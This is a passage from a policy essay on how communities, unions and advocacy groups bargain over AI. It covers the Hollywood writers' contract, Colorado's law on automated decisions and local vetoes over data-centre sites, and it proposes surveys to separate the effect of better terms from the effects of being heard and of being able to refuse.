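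The terms probably explain most of the support for the Hollywood agreement, and the strike probably produced those terms. In Colorado, it is less clear whether the terms mattered more than having a say. Advocates there supported a law that was weaker than the act it replaced, so better terms can explain their support only if they compared the law with the likely alternative, an act that nobody would enforce. They may also have felt bound by an agreement they had helped to write.

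A survey experiment could separate the three causes. Researchers would describe the same data centre and the same benefits to three groups of residents near proposed sites. The first group would read that the developer had announced the benefits without asking anyone. The second would read that the developer had listened to residents beforehand, and the third would read that residents had negotiated with a right to refuse. Any difference in responses between the first two groups would show the effect of being heard, and any further difference in the third would show the effect of the power to block. Describing more generous benefits to half of each group would show the effect of better terms.

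Real sites would give more convincing evidence. Some American towns allow data centres automatically in industrial areas, while others require the council to approve each one. Researchers could survey neighbours in both kinds of town before a proposal and again after the decision, and compare places where the developer's final terms were similar. They would need to look separately at people who had wanted no data centre, and ask them whether the council had the right to decide.

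A union could learn a lot by asking its members about each part of a contract separately. It could also survey people who work under the contract but cannot vote on it. If these workers approved of the AI terms as much as voters did, having a vote would seem to matter less than the terms.

### Who gets left out

The groups that can bargain are not always the groups that AI harms most. The writers' contract protects people the studios hire, but not novelists, translators or people who miss out on a first television job because AI has reduced the writing staff. Organised workers can also want different things from the people who live near their work sites. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that American unions want strict rules on AI but also see opportunities for their members to build data centres. A building workers' union may represent its members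 honestly but represent a family living next to the site poorly.

Unlike union leaders, the advocacy groups in Colorado did not face a vote by the tenants and job applicants whose interests they defended. But excluding organised groups would not help those people. An authority could reduce the problem by paying for independent advocates and publishing the draft terms before anyone signs them.

Local power can also defeat wider interests. If every town refuses to host data centres that the country needs, everyone loses, including the towns. In the invented example above, the neighbours suffered $5 million of harm but could have demanded up to $60 million. They have a moral claim to compensation for the harm, but could demand the rest only because they could cause delay. A poorer town with no planning powers might suffer $50 million of harm and get nothing. These problems are a good reason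 for a government to set minimum protections for every site and to limit how long a dispute can last. They are a weaker reason to take away the local power to refuse altogether, because a developer may be wrong that the country needs a particular project in a particular place.

Even a well-designed veto over a site would give residents no say over the AI models that run there. Lancaster may be able to shut down a data centre that is too noisy, but its agreement does not cover what the computers do. Colorado's law concerns automated decisions about individuals, and Coltrain and Klamann report that the framework behind it left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The writers' contract binds studios that use AI but not the companies that develop it.

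IHRB treats the anger over data centres and the concentration of power over frontier models as two signs of the same failure. They may have a common cause, but local bargaining can address only the first. If opponents blocked enough data centres, they could slow AI development by making computing power scarce. That would affect careful and careless developers alike, and it would not let nearby residents require better tests before a company releases its next model.
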